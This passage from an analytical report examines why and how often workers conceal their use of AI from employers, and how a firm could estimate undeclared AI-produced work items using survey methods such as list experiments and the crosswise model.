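Clients' written policies changed what freelancers said they would disclose. The researchers sorted the policies into five types, from a ban on AI to permission to automate the work entirely, and each freelancer in the last stage of the study read one policy of each type. Freelancers were more willing to disclose AI use proactively when a policy encouraged it. Under a ban, many thought it best to say nothing, because disclosure would only confirm misconduct.

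Clients wanted roughly the opposite. Those who prohibited AI expected freelancers who used it anyway to disclose that in some form. Those who allowed AI for minor or major tasks mostly considered disclosure unnecessary, although about half of the freelancers thought they would still have to volunteer it. A client who bans AI is therefore likely to learn the least about its use, which fits the Melbourne comparison of employers. However, the evidence only covers intentions, because freelancers were reading policies from clients they did not work for and nobody checked what they later disclosed.

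The policies were often unclear. Some supposed bans allowed AI for drafting or administrative work, and freelancers tended to think that bans permitted more than clients intended. Freelancers and clients also disagreed about what counts as minor use. Freelancers saw drafting an email as minor, while clients considered it major if the email went to customers. A client who asks freelancers to disclose "major" AI use will therefore miss some uses the client considers major, even if every freelancer complies.

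### Why the figures differ

The results disagree less when they are put on a common base. The table below uses TechRadar's reading of Deloitte's base and the Melbourne figure of 73% for employees who use AI.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share of AI users | Share of all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Ever avoided revealing AI use | 61% | 45% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Avoided revealing it at least sometimes | 42% | 31% |
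| Gillespie and colleagues | Ever presented AI content as their own | 55% | 40% |
| Deloitte's UK survey | Using AI without the employer's knowledge | 31% | 20% |
| WalkMe, 2026 | Passed off AI-generated work as their own | 32.5% | Users only |
| Microsoft | Ever used unapproved consumer AI tools | Not given | 71% |

Much of the remaining gap comes from the difference between asking whether people have ever hidden their AI use and asking what they usually do. Someone who has used AI every week for two years has had about a hundred chances to hide it, so an "ever" figure will tend to be high even if most people are open most of the time. Deloitte's respondents described their current behavior, so the closest Melbourne figure is the 42% of users who avoided revealing AI use at least sometimes. Using that figure narrows the gap with Deloitte's 31% from 30 points to 11. The surveys still differ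 in country, date and other wording.

Some pollsters ask what people would do instead of what they have done. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* describes a survey of 7,200 adults by Use.AI, a company that offers access to various AI models. 46% said they would hide AI use in their own work, while 54% thought others should disclose it. The 46% is close to the 45% of all employees in the Melbourne study who had ever avoided revealing AI use, but the similarity means little, because the Use.AI respondents were adults in general and an intention to hide AI use doesn't add an item to any denominator.

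The surveys also differ in whether they measure unapproved or undisclosed use. Microsoft's 71% figure refers to unapproved tools, so a firm that took it as the rate of concealment could overestimate or underestimate how much AI use is hidden.

Results also differ because of who answers the surveys. Most of these surveys use online panels, whose members sign up to answer questionnaires, often for a small reward. They may well be more comfortable with digital tools than the average worker. Half of the Melbourne respondents had a university education, although the researchers matched each country's sample to national figures for age, gender and region.

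Some panel members also click through without reading, which matters most when the true figure is low. Suppose 10% of respondents answered a yes-or-no question at random. Half of them would say yes, adding 5 percentage points to the result. If 9% of all respondents said they had used a banned tool, only 4 of those 9 points would come from people who had read the question. A figure such as 61% would change much less. Gillespie and colleagues say it is important to check respondents' attention in several ways, but press accounts of commercial surveys rarely mention such checks.

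Cautious respondents may also admit to less than they have done. The Melbourne researchers promised anonymity but still thought their results might understate the problem.

The surveys' sponsors have a commercial interest in the results, though this doesn't make the results wrong. WalkMe, Microsoft and Deloitte each sell services that an employer worried about uncontrolled AI use might buy, and each chose which percentages to put at the top of a press release. KPMG, which helped pay for the Melbourne study, sells similar services, but the university published its questions and response scales in full, so readers can see that the 57% is not the share who hide AI use. Few commercial releases give enough detail for that kind of check.

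### Whether hiding is becoming less common

WalkMe's surveys show the clearest sign of a decline. The company reports that the share of American AI users who had passed off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026, and the share who had pretended to know AI in a meeting fell from 45.2% to 28.3%. With samples of 1,000 and 2,037, chance could account for only about 4 points of the 16-point fall in passing off AI work.

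Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI*, took the figures as a sign that workers no longer feel a need to pretend, and WalkMe concluded that they had become more comfortable. Both readings call for caution, because if the question was whether people had ever passed off AI work as their own, a person's true answer cannot change from yes to no. A fall would then have to come from new AI users, a different mix of respondents, or people who understood the question differently or answered it less frankly.

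New users alone are unlikely to explain the drop from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5%. If existing users had kept their 2025 rate, the number of users would have had to grow by half within a year, with none of the new users passing off AI work as their own. A question limited to recent months would avoid this problem, but WalkMe's release doesn't give the exact wording.

The comparison with 2025 is also uncertain, because WalkMe may have compared answers to different questions. Its 2025 release does not mention passing off work. It reports that 49% had claimed not to use AI, which is a different behaviour, but the figure is almost the same as the 48.7% that WalkMe now gives for passing off. The two percentages may simply be similar.

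Even if the fall is real, it may not lead to more entries in the register. As AI use becomes ordinary, workers may stop thinking of it as something to confess. Many of the freelancers Hwang and colleagues interviewed saw no more reason to mention AI than to mention their email software. Such a worker would truthfully deny passing off AI work as their own and still not declare any AI use.

The total amount of hidden work can also grow while the share of AI users who hide their use falls. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. If the share of users who conceal their AI use falls by a third, as in WalkMe's figures, but the number of users grows by half, the number of people concealing it stays the same. If each of them also produces more with AI, the amount of hidden work grows.

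Other surveys cannot yet confirm a trend. The Melbourne researchers have published no earlier figures for concealment, and their fieldwork is nearly two years old. Deloitte first ran its survey in 2026 and plans to repeat it every six months. The Policy Institute at King's College London has also started to track attitudes to AI and work, and *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) presents its first findings, from April 2026. Either series could help if its researchers ask similar samples the same question about concealment each time.

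*Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses* (Cawley, 2026), a press report from November, described younger workers as still concealing their AI use. In WalkMe's 2025 survey, 62% of Gen Z employees had hidden their AI use, while 49% of employees of all ages had claimed not to use it. A small change in the age mix of a sample could therefore change the overall result. On present evidence, fewer American AI users admit to passing off AI work as their own, but nobody has shown that employers are now told about a larger share of it.

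### From workers to work items

All of these surveys count people, but the formula for true coverage uses H, the number of hidden items. Suppose 200 people produce the running example's 10,000 items a quarter, and 45% of them, or 90 people, have ever avoided revealing AI use, as in the Melbourne study. The hidden share is 8% if each of the 90 hid one AI-produced item this quarter (90 items) and 47% if each hid ten (900 items).

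On the strict count, which ignores incidental review, true coverage is 83% with 90 hidden items and 47% with 900. The survey result is the same in both cases, because asking whether people have "ever" hidden AI use counts someone who hid one item the same as someone who hid ten. It also counts someone whose only hidden item dates from last year and so adds nothing to this quarter's denominator.

Respondents also don't apply the firm's threshold for what counts as AI-produced. Someone who avoided mentioning that AI had corrected a report's grammar is part of the Melbourne 61%, but the report falls below that threshold. An analyst who avoided telling a manager about using the licensed assistant may still have an entry in the register from that tool's logs.

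## Why workers hide AI use and which work is affected

The reason staff leave AI-assisted work out of the register largely determines how closely it resembles the work they register. If an analyst leaves the AI box blank because a summary seemed too routine to mention, the summary is probably much like those in the register. Work that an analyst hides because it involved pasting client data into a banned chatbot on a personal laptop may not resemble registered work.

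### What people lose by disclosing AI use

People who admit to using AI risk looking lazy or less able. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) examines this risk in four experiments with more than 4,400 online participants. In the first, 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard for a work task. The AI group expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent, less diligent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to tell others which tool they had used.

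The second experiment suggests that such fears have a basis. In it, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation. In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers, and their pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who did not use it either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily.

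The fourth experiment, with 1,006 people, compared manual tasks, such as handwriting notes, with digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. The penalty disappeared for the digital task, and participants thought AI users were slightly better suited to it. Reif's main caution, quoted in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), is that the evaluators did not know the people they judged. Colleagues who already work together may judge each other less harshly.

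Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, reported in *The transparency dilemma*. For example, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less (Ober 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*).

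Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed its output. A worker therefore can't count on avoiding this loss of trust by having the work reviewed and saying so. Trust also fell when disclosure was mandatory.

Trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use, so hiding it is risky. A worker who cares only about trust does better to stay silent as long as the chance of exposure is lower than the trust lost by disclosing divided by the trust lost through exposure. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, silence is better unless the chance of exposure is above one half, and few workers who hand in a competent market summary are that likely to be exposed.

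Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) reports a smaller follow-up in which 94 people were asked to imagine working at a warehouse and shown a dismissal notice from the managing director to a coworker. Participants who saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT gave an average trust rating of 2.38, against 2.81 for the others, a gap of just under half a standard deviation (d = 0.46). A further experiment by the same researchers confirmed the pattern. However, people especially expect human care in a dismissal. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research in which people criticised using AI for social tasks far more than using it to write code or organise schedules.

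People's concern about how they look to others also changes how they work when money is at stake. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to categorize images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch. A human resources specialist would rate them, and 30% would be offered a second job at double the pay. Almog told some workers that the specialist would see only their accuracy, and others that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

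Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on AI was private and in 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy was also lower when it was visible, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%, even though they knew the specialist had been told to judge them only on expected accuracy. Telling workers that the specialist already knew they had a good track record did not help. When Almog later had returning workers rate one another, the workers penalised three extra uses of AI advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

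The workers in Almog's experiment could not hide their reliance on AI, so they could protect their image only by using it less. Office staff who fill in their own AI declarations can keep using AI and leave the box blank. Some probably do this to protect their image too, but the experiment did not test that.

Disclosure may also cost workers money. In 13 studies reported in *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026), 4,956 participants consistently chose lower pay for workers who had used AI. Some of the studies involved real payments to gig workers.

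### Where the penalty shrinks

The evidence on software engineers conflicts. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, showed 1,026 engineers identical code and found that they rated its author's competence 9% lower when they believed the author had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. Butler and colleagues found no effect of disclosure on ratings at Microsoft, where the estimated difference in perceived competence was d = −0.07. Their study was large enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one in the earlier experiment (d = −0.31).

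Familiarity with AI is a plausible explanation. In the earlier experiment, at a large Chinese technology company, only 41% of the engineers had adopted AI. The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted it (d = −0.46, compared with −0.02 for adopters). The Microsoft engineers, nearly all of them AI users, rated their comfort with disclosing that they generate code with AI at 6.17 out of 7.

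Schilke and Reimann, by contrast, found that even frequent AI users lost trust in people who disclosed using it. The task may matter as much as the audience. Code is technical and AI is plainly useful for writing it, whereas several of Schilke and Reimann's experiments concerned grading, job applications and creative work. Staff at a firm where everyone uses AI might therefore freely disclose using it for code changes but not for performance reviews.

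Disclosing AI use may also hurt workers more when AI did more of the work. In *How to Disclose?* (2026), a study of crowdfunding, heavy AI involvement made potential backers think a project's creator less competent, though explicit disclosure partly offset this. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), AI systems reviewed 150 real conference papers with different statements of AI use. Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research did not significantly change the ratings, but there was some evidence of lower ratings when the statement credited an AI agent or an AI author. If managers react the same way, workers have the most reason to hide AI use in the tasks where AI did the most.

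### What workers conceal and from whom

Experiments can show the downsides of disclosing AI use, but interviews are better at showing what people hide. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic's Claude had conducted. The interviews lasted 10 to 15 minutes each and were with 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists.

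The researchers looked for five things that colleagues normally infer from someone's work and that AI can obscure. Two concern identity: whether the work is in the person's own voice, and whether the person can explain and stand behind it (which the researchers call provenance). The other three concern labour: whether the person was unsure, paid attention and put in effort. Workers often tried to keep their voice and provenance clear, doing so in 344 cases and letting AI obscure them in 464. They kept uncertainty, attention and effort clear in only 50 cases and obscured them in 822.

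These figures suggest that workers are more willing to hide how little effort a task took than to put their names to text they can't defend. However, the figures don't measure hidden AI use. An employee who asks a chatbot to remove the hesitation from an email has obscured their uncertainty, even if everyone in the office knows about the chatbot.

Whether workers hid their AI use also depended on the audience. One software developer described a team whose members shared AI tools and features with each other but hid them completely from management and product staff. Van Nuenen and colleagues suggest that workers are open with peers partly because peers can often recognise AI work anyway, while managers can't.

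Managers usually decide what goes into the register, while peers often do the checking. A colleague who knows that AI wrote a code change can review it with that in mind, even if the change is missing from the register. Some hidden AI work may therefore get better review than a firm would assume.

An AI model, GPT-5.4, did the main coding of the transcripts. Two human coders checked 50 transcripts and agreed with the model on 83.2% and 85.6% of judgments about whether each kind of concealment was present and how clearly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66 for one coder and 0.70 for the other. For provenance, kappa was only 0.24 and 0.26, because the human coders found it in more transcripts than the model did. This weakens the evidence on review, since provenance includes whether workers verify what AI gives them. The contrast between identity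 and labour also appeared in both human coders' results.

Van Nuenen and colleagues argue against rules that require everyone to disclose AI use. They expect people to make the required statements but still conceal how much attention and judgment they contributed. They would rather have employers specify which acts a person must perform, which kinds of involvement must stay open to inspection, and who may inspect them.

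In one case from the interviews, the owner of a small handyman business realised that a graphic designer was passing on AI output. The owner did not ask for disclosure, but began writing instructions as if prompting the AI directly, and thought about cutting out the designer. The owner could not have learned from a "made with AI" note whether the designer had exercised any judgment.

This is a good argument against treating a ticked AI box as evidence that someone checked the work. It is a weaker argument against keeping a register, because a firm has to know which items AI produced before it can ask who checked them. The study didn't test any disclosure rule, so its prediction about statements that comply with one rests on workers' accounts of what they do now.

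For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least weekly. They found two reasons for removing signs of AI from work. Some workers wanted to avoid stigma. One trainee solicitor, for example, preferred not to mention AI to older colleagues. Others did it as quality control, because they found AI text generic or lacking context. They took pride in correcting it and saw the result as evidence of their expertise.

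Both interview studies found participants through crowdwork platforms, which offer paid online tasks and probably attract the same digitally confident people as survey panels. The participants may include few senior managers or people in highly confidential jobs. Xia and colleagues also excluded anyone whose employer banned AI, so their study can't show how people behave under a ban. Participants may have been franker with Claude than they would be with a manager, but nobody compared their accounts with their work. The interviews are good evidence that workers have a motive to hide AI use, but they don't reliably show how many work items involve hidden use.

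### Five motives and the items they hide

The table sorts the motives into five groups. Interviews or experiments support each motive, but the two right-hand columns are inferences, because none of these studies compared the errors in hidden and registered items.

| Motive | Items it would mostly hide | Errors compared with registered items | Checking by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stigma | Personal or client-facing writing, and work meant to show skill | Fewer if the author corrected the substance, otherwise similar | Less effective, because the signs of AI are gone |
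| Fear for the job | Items that AI produced almost entirely | Could be more or fewer | About the same as for human work |
| Rule-breaking | Work from banned tools or personal devices | Probably more | Less effective, because the author can't mention AI |
| Keeping time savings | Work with a fixed price or a generous deadline | Could be more or fewer | About the same as for human work |
| Thinking disclosure unnecessary | Routine documents and code | Similar or fewer | About the same as for human work |

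Stigma can lead authors to improve an item, but it can also make the item harder to review. An author who rewrites a draft to remove generic passages has to read it closely and may correct mistakes. But some edits are only cosmetic. One worker in the Anthropic interviews sometimes added a grammatical error so that colleagues would think a person had written the report. A lecturer in Xia and colleagues' study avoided words that reveal students' use of AI. Such edits leave factual errors in place and remove signs of AI use that might have prompted a reviewer to look for them.

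The author's own checking of a hidden item counts as review only if the firm also accepts authors' checks of registered items.

Workers who fear for their jobs have a reason to hide the items that would make them look easiest to replace. Participants in Reif and colleagues' first experiment expected AI use to make them look replaceable, and the handyman's designer shows that it can. These items are probably far above the threshold of one half. They could contain more errors, because the worker contributed little and may not understand the result, or fewer, because people may hand over a whole task only when AI does it well.

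The best interview evidence on rule-breaking comes from *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (Cha, Jackson and colleagues, 2026), a study of 39 blind and low-vision software professionals. Most came through professional networks and mailing lists, so the sample avoids the crowdwork problem. Eight worked for companies that banned generative AI, and five of the eight used it secretly. Three participants described using it on personal laptops. One participant who occasionally supervised others had ignored such use when the work seemed good.

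Items like these may expose confidential data, and the company can't tell from its logs how the worker made them. They probably contain more errors too, because a worker who is hiding a banned tool can't ask a colleague to check its output for typical AI mistakes. Cha and colleagues' participants had particular difficulty verifying AI output with screen readers, so their experience is a poor guide to other workers' error rates. They also had an unusually strong reason to break the rules, because AI let them do tasks that other software made hard or impossible for them.

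Some workers hide their AI use to keep the time it saves them. The developer whose team hid its tools from management finished a task in 16 minutes, did not tell the employer and used the rest of the day to extend a weekend. Consultants in the same set of interviews concealed time savings from clients who paid a fixed price. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that disclosing AI use could lower a worker's pay. Workers with this motive would hide their AI use on the items where it saves the most time, which are often large. They have time to check these items thoroughly but may prefer to spend it on something else.

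Other workers see nothing to disclose. A professor in Xia and colleagues' study did not discuss using AI for the same reason that people do not discuss using Google or Excel, and many of the freelancers in Hwang and colleagues' study mentioned it only when clients asked. Such workers have no reason to disguise their output or avoid approved tools, so their hidden items are probably the most similar to registered ones. These items are probably also the easiest to find, because a direct question should reveal them.

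Since the motives pull in different directions, hidden items could match registered ones on average and still include a dangerous minority. The following invented case divides the running example's 600 hidden items by motive, leaving out two of the five for simplicity:

| Why staff left the items out | Items | Share with a serious error | Items with a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| They thought disclosure unnecessary | 300 | 2% | 6 |
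| They feared stigma | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| They had used a banned tool | 100 | 12% | 12 |
| All hidden items | 600 | 4.7% | 28 |

If 5% of registered items contain a serious error, the 600 hidden items look slightly better overall, with 28 faulty. But 12 of those 28 are among the 100 items made with banned tools. If the firm used the logs of its licensed assistant to find the other 500, it would see an error rate of 3.2% and expect about 19 faulty items among all 600, which is 9 too few. The items that are easiest to find may be a poor sample of those that remain hidden.

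### Whether most undisclosed use is trivial

Much undisclosed AI use may be trivial editing that arguably does not belong in a register. People often ask chatbots to improve text they have already written. A software engineer in Xia and colleagues' study compared AI help to individual keystrokes, which nobody would consult a colleague about. Staff also have a reason to keep quiet about minor help, because trust fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments even when people said that AI had only proofread their work.

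The threshold of one half already excludes such editing, so the objection applies mainly to how a firm uses surveys. Suppose a staff survey suggests that 900 of the 9,000 supposedly human items involved undeclared AI use. If all 900 are over the threshold and nobody checked them, true coverage is 900 ÷ 1,900, or 47%. If AI only edited 600 of them, only 300 count as hidden AI items, and coverage is 900 ÷ 1,300, or 69%.

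But we can't assume that nearly all undisclosed use is minor. In the Anthropic interviews, one worker had AI do all the work on a database design and then became the person colleagues consulted about it. A nursery educator gave AI earlier observations of children as examples, had it write the new ones for parents in the same style, and did not tell colleagues. People who fear for their jobs or want to keep the time they save also have more reason to hide that AI wrote a whole report than that it corrected a comma.

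Small requests can also leave AI doing most of the work. A programmer who accepts one suggested line at a time may never make a request that seems worth declaring, yet finish with a code change written mostly by AI. An analyst who asks a chatbot to "tidy up" half a page of notes may get four pages back. Both might honestly describe what they did as editing, so a firm has to ask how much of the finished work came from AI.

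## Estimating the hidden share from survey answers

A firm can ask its own staff how much AI work they leave undeclared, using its own threshold and covering the quarter it wants to report. To estimate the number of hidden items from their answers, the firm first corrects for under-reporting, the gap between what people do and what they admit in a survey. It then converts the corrected share of people into a number of work items.

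Staff who leave the AI box blank on a form have much the same reasons to hide their AI use in a survey. Promising anonymity helps with those who fear their manager, but less with those who would rather not admit the behaviour even to themselves. Three common ways to reduce the problem are asking people about their colleagues, list experiments and the crosswise model.

### Asking about colleagues

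Respondents to a peer question answer it twice, once about themselves and once about people like them. If they misreport only their own behavior, their answers about others should be more accurate.

Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers' use. About 60% said they used AI, and about 90% said their peers did. Imas told Chicago Booth Review (*Why Students Lie About Using AI*, 2025) that the median answer for peers was four to five days a week, while the most common answer for the students' own use was zero to one day.

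The researchers then asked other undergraduates to explain the gap. According to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*, most cited shame and worries about seeming unable to do the work. The researchers concluded that students under-report their use. Imas estimated the true figure at about 90%, partly from seeing ChatGPT open on laptops in class, but acknowledged that the team had no record of what students did.

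The main objection is that people overestimate what their peers do. The Hechinger Report notes that students often overestimate their peers' heavy drinking, drug use and casual sex. AI use is easy to notice on a campus, and one student in the follow-up survey thought a small group of heavy users had led others to assume most students were using it. The follow-up can't show whether students overestimate AI use, because its 98 participants were also guessing about other people.

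The wording of the peer question causes a further problem. Imas said it was about a representative friend, while The Hechinger Report said it was about the average student. If 60% of students use AI, the typical student uses it, and honest, well-informed students would all answer yes. The 90% may therefore be the share of respondents who think AI use is typical, rather than an estimate of how many students use it. A gap between 60% and 90% could arise even if nobody under-reported. The answers on frequency are harder to explain this way, although Imas was comparing a median with a most common answer.

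A firm can avoid the wording problem by asking for a number, such as how many of a worker's ten closest colleagues handed in undeclared AI-produced work last month. Dividing the average answer by ten gives an estimated share. But respondents can only report what they have seen or guessed, and they often don't know about their colleagues' undeclared work. The method would work best among workers like the developers Van Nuenen and colleagues interviewed, who shared their tools with each other and hid them from management.

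Workers may also overstate their own AI use, and Imas expects this where employers encourage it. Staff at such a firm might exaggerate how much they use AI and still conceal which items it wrote. A large gap between workers' answers about themselves and about their colleagues is a reason to distrust the direct answers, but a firm shouldn't use it to calculate a correction.

### List experiments

A list experiment hides each person's answer to a sensitive question inside a count. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. The control group sees a few harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week". The treatment group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I handed in AI-produced work this quarter without declaring it". Respondents in both groups report only how many of the statements are true, not which ones.

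Since the groups are alike on average, any difference between their mean counts should come from the extra statement:

estimated share = mean count in the treatment group − mean count in the control group

If the means are 2.25 and 1.90, an estimated 35% of respondents have handed in undeclared AI work.

A list experiment is less precise than a direct question because answers to the harmless statements add random variation. The standard error of the estimate is √(s₁² ÷ n₁ + s₀² ÷ n₀), where s is the standard deviation of the counts in each group and n is the group's size. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 47%. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of error of about 3 points. To get within 5 points with a list experiment, a firm would need about 3,000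 people in each group. If the firm in the running example has 200 staff, its interval would be roughly 7% to 63%.

The estimate also assumes that chance alone decided who saw which list, that the sensitive statement did not change how people responded to the harmless ones, and that people count truthfully. Truthful counting is hardest for people to whom all or none of the harmless statements apply. A worker for whom all five statements are true would reveal the secret by answering "five", so the worker may answer "four" instead. Researchers reduce this risk by including one harmless statement that nearly everyone will accept and another that nearly everyone will reject.

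*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used this method with 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023. The control group saw four harmless statements, such as one about receiving a top mark. A second group saw the same four plus a statement about having cheated with ChatGPT, and a third saw the four plus one about intending to. The control group then answered both sensitive questions directly.

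| | Mean count, control group | Mean count with the sensitive statement | Estimate from the list | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had cheated with ChatGPT | 1.82 | 2.06 | 23.7% | 9.6% |
| Intended to cheat with ChatGPT | 1.82 | 2.04 | 21.6% | 22.5% |

Taken at face value, the first row means only about two in five students who had cheated admitted it when asked. But the uncertainty is large. The list estimate has a standard error of 6.8 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 10% to 37%. The 14-point gap between the two methods has a standard error of 7 points, so it is only just distinguishable from zero.

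Estimates for subgroups are even less reliable. Nguyen and Goto estimated the rate at about 33% among women in their later years of study and 43 percentage points lower among newly enrolled women, which implies an impossible rate of about −10% for the second group. A firm that compared its departments in this way could easily get similar results.

The second row shows no under-reporting of intentions. Students can be expelled for cheating but are unlikely to be expelled for planning to cheat, so they may have felt free to answer honestly. If so, how much people under-report depends on what they risk by answering, even on the same topic. Many workers who don't declare their AI use have broken no rule, and they may under-report less than these students did about cheating. Workers who have used a banned tool are in much the same position as students who have cheated.

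Careless respondents can also inflate the estimate. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five. That difference of 0.5 pulls the estimate toward 50%, whatever the true rate. If a fifth of Nguyen and Goto's respondents had answered this way, a true rate of about 17% would have produced their 23.7%.

Newton (2025) used a modified list experiment with students in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, and *Unveiling the Use of AI Tools for Written Assignments among Students* (2025) is a registered plan for two list experiments with 600 students in the Philippines. Nobody appears to have published a list experiment or a crosswise survey on employees' AI use, so a firm has no measured rate of under-reporting to borrow.

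### The crosswise model

The crosswise model protects respondents by pairing the sensitive statement with a harmless one whose frequency the researcher already knows. A worker might see these two:

- I handed in AI-produced work this quarter without declaring it.
- My mother was born in January, February or March.

The worker chooses between "both are true or both are false" and "exactly one is true" instead of responding to each statement separately. As long as the firm doesn't know when the worker's mother was born, neither choice reveals whether the statement about AI work is true.

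Let p be the share of workers for whom the sensitive statement is true, q the known share for the harmless one, and λ the share who choose "both or neither". Those who choose it are either people for whom both statements are true or people for whom both are false:

λ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Solving for p gives the estimator:

p = (λ + q − 1) ÷ (2q − 1)

About a quarter of people are born in the first three months of the year, so q = 0.25. If 60% of workers choose "both or neither", then p = (0.60 + 0.25 − 1) ÷ (0.50 − 1) = −0.15 ÷ −0.50, or 30%. The formula assumes that the two statements are unrelated, that q is right and that everybody follows the instructions. It can't be used when q = 0.5, because the answers then don't depend on p.

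With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error here is about 6 points on either side, half that of the list experiment, because every respondent sees the sensitive statement and only one harmless statement adds noise. With 200 respondents, it is about 14 points.

Careless answers bias this method as well. Someone who chooses at random picks "both or neither" half the time, and putting λ = 0.5 into the formula gives p = 50%. If a share c of respondents answer at random, the estimate becomes:

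estimated p = (1 − c) × true p + c ÷ 2

| True share | Estimate if nobody answers at random | If 10% do | If 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| 30% | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, nobody has hidden anything, but the survey could still produce an estimate of 10%. Careless answers inflate estimates from a direct yes-or-no question in the same way, but the crosswise instructions are unfamiliar and take some thought, so more people are likely to misread them or give up.

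This makes it risky to judge the crosswise model by whether it produces higher figures than direct questions, since confusion alone can raise a low figure. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (2020) discusses a 2017 study in which Höglinger and Diekmann found such false positives and concluded that the model, as earlier studies had used it, did not produce more valid data than direct questioning. The 2020 paper argues that researchers can correct the problem, and *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) also proposes an adjustment.

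One simple correction is to add a second crosswise question with a sensitive statement that is false for everyone, such as having handed in work on a day when the firm was closed and its systems were down. The true share is zero, so the formula returns c ÷ 2, where c is the share of respondents who answer at random. If it returns 10%, about 20% of respondents answered at random. An estimate of 18% for undeclared AI work would then fall to (0.18 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or 10%. The correction works only if people are equally careless with both questions.

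Unfamiliar questions can also make people wary. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that methods meant to reduce false answers sometimes fail because they confuse respondents or make the topic seem more sensitive. A worker who had never thought of undeclared drafting as misconduct may wonder why the firm is taking such care to protect the answer. Imas said in the interview that randomising devices work less well when people don't want to admit the behaviour to themselves.

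For a firm of 200 people, an anonymous direct question is usually the better choice, preferably with an outside organisation collecting the answers. It probably underestimates the true share, and the firm can show how large the error might be by calculating the true share for several rates of honesty. If nobody falsely confesses, the true share is the admitted share divided by the proportion of undisclosed users who admit their use. If 20% of staff admit it, the true share is 20% if every such user was honest and 40% if only half were. A company with several thousand staff could add a crosswise question and a check for careless answers.

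### From people to items

A firm can estimate H, the number of hidden items, by multiplying four quantities:

hidden items = AI users × items per user × share of those items that are AI-produced × share of AI-produced items left undeclared

The firm can get the number of items per person from its delivery records. National surveys can help it check the number of AI users, if it notes how each survey defines a user. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of respondents in work used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. The data come from a quarterly survey of about 5,000 American adults per wave. By August the figure was 40.5%, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses the same survey.

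In the same month, Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. A firm could therefore count half of its staff as AI users, or a sixth, depending on how often someone must use AI to be counted. Someone who uses AI three times a year produces almost none of the AI-produced items in a given quarter. Daily use also varied by industry, from 44% in technology to 24% in professional services.

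Asking staff whether they use AI is more reliable than inferring it from their job titles. Bick and colleagues showed workers up to ten tasks typical of their occupation and asked which they performed and which they used AI for. Among people who prepare research reports, 60.7% used AI for that task, one of the highest rates in the survey. The task alone explained only about 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it, while the task and the individual together explained 44%. Two analysts who write the same kind of market summary may therefore differ in whether they use AI to do it.

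The share of a user's items that are AI-produced is harder to find. The closest survey measure is the share of working hours in which people use AI. US workers used generative AI in 6.3% of their working hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. In the same quarter, 39.2% of employed adults had used it for work in the past week, so users spent roughly 16% of their hours with it. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* that workers in computer and mathematical occupations, including those who don't use AI, used it in 15.1% of their total hours.

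These figures are approximate because respondents choose from broad time ranges. A person who used AI for one to four hours on each of five working days could have spent 5 to 20 hours on it. The economists take the midpoint, 12.5 hours.

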